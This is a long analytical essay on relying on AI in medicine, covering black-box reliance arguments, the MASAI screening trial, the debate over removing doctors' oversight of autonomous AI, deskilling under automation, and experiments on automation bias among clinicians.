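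The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that medicine doesn't make understanding a condition of use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Doctors may use a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows if rigorous studies show that its benefits outweigh its harms.
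2. Explanations in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on one adds less safety than it appears to.
3. Researchers can measure an AI system's accuracy without knowing how it works, just as they can measure a drug's effects.

Doctors may therefore rely on an opaque system that has performed well in rigorous studies.

The history of heart drugs supports the second premise. In the 1980s many doctors gave patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, reasoning that such beats can precede a fatal rhythm. In a randomised trial, two of these drugs suppressed the beats but more than doubled the death rate, so the doctors' reasoning had led them to harm patients.

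In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma support this position with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. For software, the signs of reliability are verification and validation of the program, results that stay stable when conditions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also point out that if a second program explains the first, people still need a reason to trust the second.

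However, they regard reliability only as a reason to believe an output, not as a reason to act on it. The endocrinologist might have good reason to believe the lump is cancer and still advise the 92-year-old woman against surgery.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for relying on proven performance comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of them, two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports the results:

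| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial included 105,934 women. With AI support, radiologists found about one extra cancer for every 700 women screened, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but a clear fall in interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, would suggest that radiologists were finding dangerous ones earlier. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse but doesn't establish a fall. The trial did not measure deaths from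 breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

The radiologists got these results without being able to follow how the network reached a score, which is strong evidence against the idea that good care requires following it. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI and could inspect the marked areas, so the trial does not show that the human check was unnecessary. In a trial of software for diabetic eye disease, by contrast, no specialist reviewed the images at the point of care. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software caught 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Control in that trial came from testing the software and deciding where to use it.

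### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug's composition stays the same from year to year, but a vendor can change a model overnight, and a trial result applies only to the version tested. The MASAI trial needed about two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, during which a vendor can release several versions. Ploug and Holm distinguish "locked" models from self-modifying ones, whose accuracy and bias may change during use, and propose telling patients how the system performed when it was last tested. The comparison with drugs would still hold if a hospital used only locked models and treated every update as a new product, but patients would then wait longer for improvements.

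A locked model can also become less accurate when the patients change. The Korean deterioration model, for example, lost its advantage over an older score when applied to American patients with septic shock. Similarly, an antibiotic stays the same while bacteria become resistant to it. Hospitals respond by testing samples for resistance, without expecting every doctor to understand the chemistry. The comparison with drugs supports continuous monitoring of AI much better than one-off approval.

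Doctors also get less feedback on many AI outputs than on drugs. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can measure its blood level and see over some weeks whether the patient improves. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out for two years, if at all. So individual doctors are even less likely to notice that an AI system has become less reliable.

Alon Bergman, Wachter and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel think the drug model is inadequate for AI that keeps changing. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that they call for a licensing system like the one for doctors.

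### The case against the doctor's check

In August 2026, Emanuel went further in a *JAMA* essay with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They argued that autonomous AI may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. The argument, as set out in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), comes down to this:

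1. On some tasks AI alone is more accurate than doctors alone, or soon will be.
2. On those tasks, doctors who can override the AI introduce more errors than they remove.
3. Patients should get the most accurate care available.

If so, hospitals should drop the doctor's check for those tasks. The essay names five candidates: gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

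The second premise could be true even of good doctors. Let a be the share of AI outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that the doctor corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides. The check reduces the number of errors only if:

c × (1 − a) > f × a

Suppose a doctor corrects 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 1% of right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases. The doctor corrects 800 and adds 90, which leaves 290. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, it makes only 10 errors. The doctor corrects 8 and adds about 100, which leaves 102, more than the AI made alone. Emanuel makes the same point, also using 99.9%, in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

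The calculation assumes that doctors keep overriding at the same rate, although a sensible doctor would override a nearly perfect system less often. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the 99.9% example, the check is still worthwhile if each error it removes is more than about 12 times as harmful as each error it adds. That is plausible if the doctor catches missed brain haemorrhages and adds some unnecessary blood tests, but not if the doctor's wrong overrides lead to missed diagnoses.

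For the first premise, the essay draws on studies such as one in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Newer models have since replaced o3, so its score probably understates what AI can now do with a written case. The essay also cites a trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. For the second premise, the essay relies mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments.

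The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in its case. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, LLMs can still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and a few recent studies found doctors alone as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also makes an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. By the essay's own account, then, MASAI can't serve as evidence for removing the doctor.

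Two of the four authors have a direct financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI-based primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can redo, but they are a reason to look closely at which studies the authors counted. Epocrates notes that the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which showed no clear AI advantage, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That seems fair given how fast models improve.

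### Replies to the essay

Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he questions how the AI will get those facts, since patients often don't know which parts of their story matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

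In a response published in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that the lay people in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a real patient would have been unlikely to do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI chatted with patients before the doctor saw them. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than the doctors', even though the doctors had access to the AI's. That result makes it hard to argue that AI does well only when a doctor has prepared the facts.

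The physician Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that most studies in this debate measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and that better steps don't always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Because the LLM was supporting clinicians, the trial provides little evidence about AI working alone, but it shows why good recommendations are not enough evidence of better outcomes. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the essay's claim "unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that more real-world studies are needed and says that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds them back.

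Other critics question whether accuracy on separate tasks is the right measure. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so also has an interest in this debate, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Wachter compares doctors to doormen, whose contributions beyond opening doors an employer may notice only after replacing them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen doesn't lead to deaths, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows that diagnosis needs to improve, but not how many of those errors an autonomous AI would avoid. Neither Whyte's objection nor Wachter's justifies letting a doctor override an AI's more accurate diagnosis, because the doctor could keep the other parts of the job without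 that power.

### What each position means for an unusual patient

Those who require understanding would say that the endocrinologist has effective control if she can explain the decision about this patient, answer the patient's challenge, and change the decision. The arguments above suggest that she must also know where the tool tends to fail, but need not know how it calculates. For London, someone must have tested the tool properly and must keep testing it. This gives a hospital control over the system, because it can notice a pattern of errors and withdraw the tool, but an error in a particular patient's case may still go unnoticed. According to the essay, control lies with the people who decide which tasks the AI may do alone and who compare its results with those of doctors. On this view, a doctor's power to override single outputs may make control worse.

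For an ordinary patient with a typical lump, these views can all support following a well-tested tool. They lead to different decisions when the patient is unusual, because average accuracy can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 patients are typical and the AI is right about 98% of them, while 500 are unusual and it is right about 60%. Its overall accuracy is still about 96%. Gitau gives the example of bone marrow software that does well on typical plasma cells but could fail on the variants most common in aggressive disease, where a correct answer matters most.

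A doctor's check could prevent many of the AI's 200 errors among the 500 unusual patients. A doctor who corrects half of those errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the AI's right answers would reduce the total to 130. But if the same doctor overrides at the same rates among the 9,500 typical patients, errors there rise from 190 to about 1,026. How much the check helps therefore depends on whether the doctor can tell which patients are unusual.

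The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in 1954. A formula might predict with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Defenders of formulas have long replied that people see such exceptions too often. The *JAMA* essay makes a similar complaint about doctors who distrust algorithms, while Parsons and Rodman stress how often real patients fall outside the norms of the trials behind the guidelines. Both could be right, since exceptions may be common and doctors may still misjudge which patients are exceptions.

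Software can find some of the exceptions. Toma and Yusupov propose a second program that flags patients who differ greatly from those in the training data, and Gitau recommends models that decline to answer when they are unsure. These methods can work when the unusual feature is in the data. But the patient with stairs at home may look ordinary in the record, so a person or an AI that interviews patients would have to ask about things like that.

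The 92-year-old woman who refuses surgery is a different sort of exception, because the tool may be right about her cancer and surgery may still be the wrong choice. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". But a study that scores treatment decisions by whether they follow the guideline would count her doctor's decision not to operate as an error. Some of the decisions used as evidence that doctors make AI-assisted care worse may therefore have been right for the patient. Researchers can find out how many only by recording what each patient wanted and what happened afterwards.

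## How skill and attention may decline when AI does the work

A doctor's check helps an unusual patient only if the doctor can tell that the patient is unusual. Doctors learn to do this by working through cases, and AI takes over some of that work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers had automated normal running and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when something went wrong. She argued that automation removes the practice operators need to be able to take over.

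### Bainbridge's ironies

An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner when they have to run it by hand. They usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day. Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade like this. Later evidence from aviation, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, suggests that manual skills hold up fairly well, while the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next suffers more. If the same is true of doctors, they are more likely to lose judgement than manual technique.

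People also remember knowledge best when they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Hospitals may be in a similar position, since many radiologists who now supervise AI learned to read scans without it.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks this knowledge, however skilled they are. A doctor called to a patient whom software has been monitoring all night has the same problem, and needs time with the chart rather than retraining.

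Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A hospital that makes doctors click "reviewed" on every AI output should expect a similar problem.

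A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought the operator could only judge whether the decisions seemed acceptable overall, which is close to what a doctor does when checking an AI output against the patient. The final irony she described was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

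### Lost practice, lost attention and never learning

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They use the phrase for several effects, from fading skill to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In medicine, it helps to separate three mechanisms because they lead to different predictions.

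| | Who is affected | How fast | Performance with the AI off | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | Clinicians who once had the skill | Slowly | Worse than their own earlier level | Renewed practice with feedback |
| Lost attention | Any clinician | From the first day | Normal, once they know they are on their own | A prompt, a break or a spell without AI |
| Never learning | Trainees | Over the course of training | Worse than that of trainees who learned without AI | Teaching the skill for the first time |

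*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate a task to AI may be reasonable and efficient, but together these decisions erode the skill. It calls deskilling the most visible of the failures it discusses, because a clinician who used to pass an assessment now does worse. But the decline is visible only if someone repeats the assessment with the AI off.

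Lost attention is harder to detect in a formal test than lost skill, because being tested can restore attention. A cardiologist who knows that the software is off and an examiner is watching will look carefully. Evidence of lost attention has to come from ordinary work with AI, such as the errors clinicians miss. The British position statement *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* warns that clinicians who don't have to stay active while supervising AI are more likely to make errors than those who intervene consistently.

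A trainee can work hard and still never learn a skill that AI performs for them. *Neverskilling*, by the physician Grover, describes a trainee who does nearly all of their early colonoscopies with software that draws boxes around suspected polyps. Because the trainee has rarely had to search the screen unaided, they may not develop a systematic way of doing so. Trainees may also adopt the AI's own errors or biases, which Berzin calls "mis-skilling" in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. If the software regularly missed flat polyps, for instance, a trainee might come to overlook them too.

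A real case may fit more than one row of the table. Unaided detection fell in a Polish colonoscopy study, and Grover notes that one possible explanation is that endoscopists had changed how they searched the screen because they expected the software to mark suspicious areas. Such a habit would begin as lost attention but might persist for a while without the software. Testing the same endoscopists again after a few days without AI could help distinguish a habit from a lost skill. A quick recovery would suggest a habit, and a slow one would suggest that they needed retraining.

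Some declines began before AI arrived. *Chest auscultation*, an article on listening to the heart and lungs, notes that doctors were already getting worse at this before "smart" stethoscopes that interpret the sounds. Researchers who started measuring doctors' skill when a hospital bought these stethoscopes could wrongly attribute the existing decline to them. The article adds that a doctor who already listens well could sharpen the skill by forming a view first and then comparing it with the AI's.

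Direct evidence on this was scarce when Natali, Marconi and colleagues reviewed the literature in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*. The 22 articles in their systematic review were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Some treated over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others as its result. Both could be right, since doctors who rely on AI get less practice, and losing skill gives them more reason to rely on it.

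### Ontological deskilling

Even doctors who keep practising and stay alert might become less able to judge a case, because medicine has changed what counts as the disease. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) gives this problem its name. Doctors learn diseases as recurring patterns of symptoms, findings and outcomes, but precision medicine regroups patients by molecular and computed features to choose treatments. Breast cancer, for example, is now divided into several molecular subtypes that respond to different drugs, and some drugs treat any tumour with a certain genetic alteration, whichever organ it is in. Algorithms can also sort patients into groups that predict an outcome without revealing its cause. The doctor may then have to treat a condition that appears only in data and cannot be seen or felt.

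Germenis's clearest example is minimal residual disease. After treatment for a blood cancer, a patient may meet all the conventional criteria for remission while a sensitive molecular test still finds traces of malignant material. The patient has not relapsed, but the result may mean a relapse is coming. How worrying the result is depends on the sensitivity of the test, the type of cancer and the treatments available, and even a haematologist with thirty years' experience can't judge it by examining the patient.

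Germenis lists four signs of ontological deskilling:

- The clinician performs well when patients fit the familiar diagnoses.
- The clinician becomes disoriented when a molecular subtype or risk score separates patients who used to share a diagnosis.
- The clinician struggles to translate between a diagnosis, a biomarker profile, a risk score and a treatment decision.
- The clinician remains confident even though the learned pattern no longer fits.

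Practising without AI makes up for lost practice, but it wouldn't help here. The haematologist would only be practising how to recognise remission by the older criteria, which she can already do. A test with the AI off could also miss the problem, because she might get every conventional case right. Experts are more at risk than trainees because long experience with the old categories makes them feel sure of their judgements. Germenis distinguishes this problem from a skill becoming obsolete, because doctors still need the older skill to examine patients, make diagnoses and explain them, even though it is no longer enough.

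The argument is conceptual, and Germenis presents no measurements. One objection is that doctors have long managed conditions they can't perceive, such as high blood pressure in someone who feels well. They learned to by seeing what happened to patients with different readings. Germenis would answer that precision medicine keeps regrouping patients, so the patterns may not recur for long enough for doctors to build the same expertise. That may be true of cancer genetics but not of most general practice, and Germenis expects the problem to vary by field. "Deskilling" is arguably the wrong word when nobody has lost a skill, but the problem still limits how doctors can check results. For example, looking well neither confirms nor refutes a positive test for residual disease, so the doctor can only repeat the test, look for other evidence or wait to see whether the cancer returns.

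### How a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models the loss of practice mathematically. In the model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. For example, doctors and an AI tool at a hospital might both look for missed fractures on X-rays. The tool usually works, but the doctors have to find the fractures alone when it is unavailable or when a new scanner produces images unlike those it was tested on.

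In the model, skill fades by 15% per period unless the organisation rebuilds it by keeping some routine work for people to do themselves or by paying for separate training. Both cost money. The organisation chooses how much skill to rebuild so as to minimise its total cost, counting the harm from every error it expects to miss, including those during future interruptions.

A better tool makes human skill less valuable while the tool works, because it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. In the model, when staff with no specialist skill gain one unit of it, detection rises from 47% to 59% alongside the weakest tool, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% alongside the best. With no tool at all, it would rise from 13% to 30%, but interruptions are too rare to justify building much skill for them.

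Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their tool. Each has had a long spell in which the tool worked, and then the tool fails:

| Quality of tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
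| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the interruption begins, the organisation with the best tool catches not much more than the 12.6% of fractures that people with no specialist training would catch. It starts rebuilding skill at once and nearly catches up within ten periods, but that doesn't help the patients whose fractures it missed at the start.

Over a long run that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best tool still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest tool, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. During the interruptions themselves, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. A hospital that cares only about the average would therefore be right to let the skill decline. In the model, guaranteeing that staff can always catch at least half of the errors without the tool adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best tool and nothing to the costs of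 the other two, much as Bainbridge's final irony would suggest.

Incentives can make the loss of skill worse. With the middle tool, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of them, rather than 50%, when the tool first fails.

### The arithmetic of detection

The detection figures come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct work from their readiness to raise an alarm. The formula is:

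hit rate = Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate))

- **Hit rate** is the share of errors that the person catches.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of correct items that the person wrongly flags as errors.
- **d′** (pronounced "d-prime") is the person's sensitivity. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling errors from correct work.
- **Φ** (the Greek letter phi) converts a number into a share. It gives the proportion of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below that number. Φ(0) is 50%.
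- **z** does the reverse. Because 5% of the curve lies below −1.645, z(5%) is −1.645.

In Gan and Gan's model, each source of evidence adds to the square of d′. People without specialist training contribute 0.25. The organisation with the best tool has kept enough skill to add 0.48, and the tool would add 16 but contributes nothing when it is down. So d′ is √(0.25 + 0.48), or about 0.85. The calculations below use 0.856, the slightly higher value that results from not rounding the 0.48 first. At a false-alarm rate of 5%:

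hit rate = Φ(0.856 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.789) ≈ 21.5%

If the same people become more suspicious and accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, z is −0.842, and:

hit rate = Φ(0.856 − 0.842) = Φ(0.014) ≈ 50.6%

If doctors question more reports, they can catch more than twice as many errors without gaining any skill. Suppose they check 1,000 X-ray reports, of which 50 are wrong. If they wrongly question 5% of the correct reports, they catch about 11 errors and raise about 48 needless queries. If they wrongly question 20%, they catch about 25 errors and raise 190 needless queries. That is roughly ten more needless queries for each extra error caught. This could be worthwhile for a few days if the errors are missed spinal fractures and the hospital has enough staff to look into the queries.

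If retraining starts only when the tool fails, it comes too late to protect the first patients. Suppose skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, staff must begin with about 1.37 times that level of skill (1 ÷ 0.9³). They can begin with less if some training is already under way or if working without the tool restores skill quickly.

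### Tests with known errors

Gan and Gan propose directly measuring how much skill a hospital's staff have kept, since counts of reviewers or training hours don't show it. The hospital would choose the type of error that matters, such as a missed fracture, and assemble new cases for which independent experts have settled the right answer. Where natural errors are too rare, it would plant known ones among correct cases. Doctors would work through some cases with the AI and others without it. The hospital would record false alarms as well as errors caught, since a doctor who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Repeating the test at intervals would show how fast unaided skill fades.

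Scoring the AI alone on the same cases can also reveal whether doctors defer to it. Suppose that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, doctors alone catch 50% of errors and the AI alone catches 80%. If their evidence is independent and the doctors make full use of both sources, the model predicts that together they will catch about 91%. If together they catch only 80%, the doctors are adding nothing, probably because they follow the AI even when it is wrong or because they make the same mistakes it does. Part of the gap may also arise because the AI shows only a yes or a no instead of a graded score.

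These tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. For the organisation with the middle tool, whose unaided d′ is 1.645, that is precise enough to distinguish its present skill from the much higher level needed to catch 90% of errors, but not to detect one period's loss. To detect that loss, a hospital would have to pool results from many doctors or wait longer between tests. Tests with planted errors also show only how well doctors catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

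Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's everyday output, and giving people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. This could detect lapses in attention that a formal test would miss. They warn that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. People may also learn to spot planted errors but not real ones. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In live care, a planted error could also reach a patient. A hospital could reduce these problems by planting errors rarely and intercepting any that a doctor approves. It could measure doctors' unaided skill separately, on past cases.

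*Insuring the Fallback* (2026), an economic model, suggests that liability insurance can help buyers identify providers that have kept their skill only if insurers inspect how people actually work with the AI.

### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose their numbers for illustration, so 21.5% is not an estimate for any real hospital. Their proof of the direction of the effect requires that people and the tool provide separate evidence, and that a better tool reduces the benefit of extra human skill. In the model, the second condition holds whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. It also holds at lower rates if the tool catches at least half of the errors when used by people without specialist training. Some real tools might instead make expertise more valuable as they improve, for example by showing details that only an expert can interpret.

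A better tool makes expertise less valuable only if people also contribute something while the tool works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models skill as something a firm needs when the AI fails, and Gan and Gan note that in such a model a better tool would not by itself reduce the value of expertise. If AI were so accurate that doctors who checked it added more errors than they removed, their skill would already be worthless on ordinary days, and a hospital would keep it only for days when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

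The model also assumes that everyone knows when the tool has failed. This is realistic for an outage but not for a gradual loss of accuracy, which can occur when a hospital's patients change. Doctors who don't know the tool is failing have no reason to become more suspicious and may follow its wrong answers. The model leaves out automation bias and lost attention, which could make doctors even less likely to catch the tool's errors. It assumes that managers foresee the loss of skill, but a hospital that never measures skill may not know it has a choice to make.

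It is still unclear whether the mechanism operates in hospitals. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the colonoscopy and aviation studies they cite found weaker unaided performance but did not isolate its cause. They propose giving a tool to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it before and after it arrives. A separate randomised trial of extra training could show whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline.

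### Skills that may be safe to lose

Doctors do not necessarily need to keep every skill they have ever had. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of evidence on earlier technologies contradicts the fear of deskilling, and Natali and colleagues describe optimists who see AI as another aid like the stethoscope. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the related objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. Their argument is persuasive for agents, but much less so for a tool that measures a heart chamber.

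Giving up a narrow skill may also leave more time for judgement. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that losing technical skill could become a form of "re-skilling" if people use the freed capacity well. It also says there is no sure way to stop people from handing over the same skill first every time.

Grover sorts skills by how safely doctors can hand them over. Few teachers would insist that every doctor be able to calculate a chemotherapy dose from a paper chart if the prescribing software is robust and audited. Doctors can hand over finding polyps only in part. Clinical reasoning and recognising that a patient is getting worse are much harder to hand over, because doctors need these skills to notice when the AI is wrong. The same task can involve more than one kind of skill. A doctor who has forgotten how to calculate a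 dose can manage, but still needs to recognise one that is ten times too high.

How much skill to keep also depends on what else a hospital can do when the AI fails. Gan and Gan point out that the human reserve can be small, or even zero, if the organisation can safely delay the decision or has another good way of checking. A clinic can postpone a routine screening colonoscopy until the software is running again, but ward staff have to notice septic shock right away. Delay also wouldn't help with a kind of polyp that the software fails to mark, because the endoscopist has to find it while the software seems to be working.

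## Experiments on whether doctors can tell good AI advice from bad

Hospitals already rely on doctors to catch AI errors. To test how well they do this, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, along with AI advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others, and record what the clinicians decide.

To test whether doctors can tell good AI advice from bad, an experiment must measure how often they accept correct advice as well as how often they catch errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who rejects a quarter of its advice at random will catch 5 of the 20 errors and may look careful, but she will also reject 20 pieces of good advice. She accepts 75% of both the right and the wrong advice, so she can't tell them apart. A colleague who accepts 95% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong can tell them apart. Accepting wrong advice (automation bias) and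 rejecting right advice (under-reliance) are therefore both failures of checking.

Experiments also need to measure how doctors score without advice, to show whether advice helped or harmed them. If doctors score 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, the right advice may have raised their score, the wrong advice may have lowered it, or both. Several of the best-known experiments did not measure this baseline.

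### Physicians with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the recommendations as the model had written them. The other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

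Physicians given the unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unmodified advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because only three of the flawed group's six cases had one. If that group matched the other group's 90.5% on its three clean cases, it must have got about 62% of the other three right to average about 76%. On this estimate, the errors often misled physicians, but physicians still chose the right diagnosis in most of the cases with an error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

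In the trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A confident wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a physician, and nobody would call that automation bias. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports their objection. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

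To measure the harm from flawed AI advice and test whether the AI label adds to it, the Qazi trial would need three more groups working on the same vignettes. One would get no advice. The other two would get the right and the flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a senior colleague. Comparing flawed AI advice with no advice would show how much harm it does. Comparing the drop caused by the AI's errors with the drop caused by the colleague's would show whether the label matters. To detect an extra harm half the size of the 14-point gap as reliably as the original trial detected that gap, each group would need about eight times as many physicians as the 22 in each original group.

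The objection seems right about the name of the effect, but it matters less to hospitals. An AI error is just as dangerous to a patient even if the doctor would have missed the same error in a colleague's letter. AI could even make this existing weakness matter more because, unlike a colleague, a system can give advice on every patient.

### Mammograms and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. For each image they saw a suggested category that the researchers had prepared, but which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

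Sánchez reports the first two columns of figures below. The last column combines them for the 40 test mammograms, 28 of which had a correct suggestion.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

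Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Overall, the less experienced readers did worse than that, and the very experienced ones did about as well. Part of the reason is that all three groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. They also followed most of the wrong ones, so the experiment shows under-reliance as well as automation bias. Some of the rejections may only reflect the ordinary disagreement between radiologists over neighbouring categories.

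The figures compare the readers' grading after wrong suggestions with their grading after right ones. They don't include how the readers would have graded the same images without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones harmed.

### Where readers look

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test whether readers also look less carefully when they have AI. Ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

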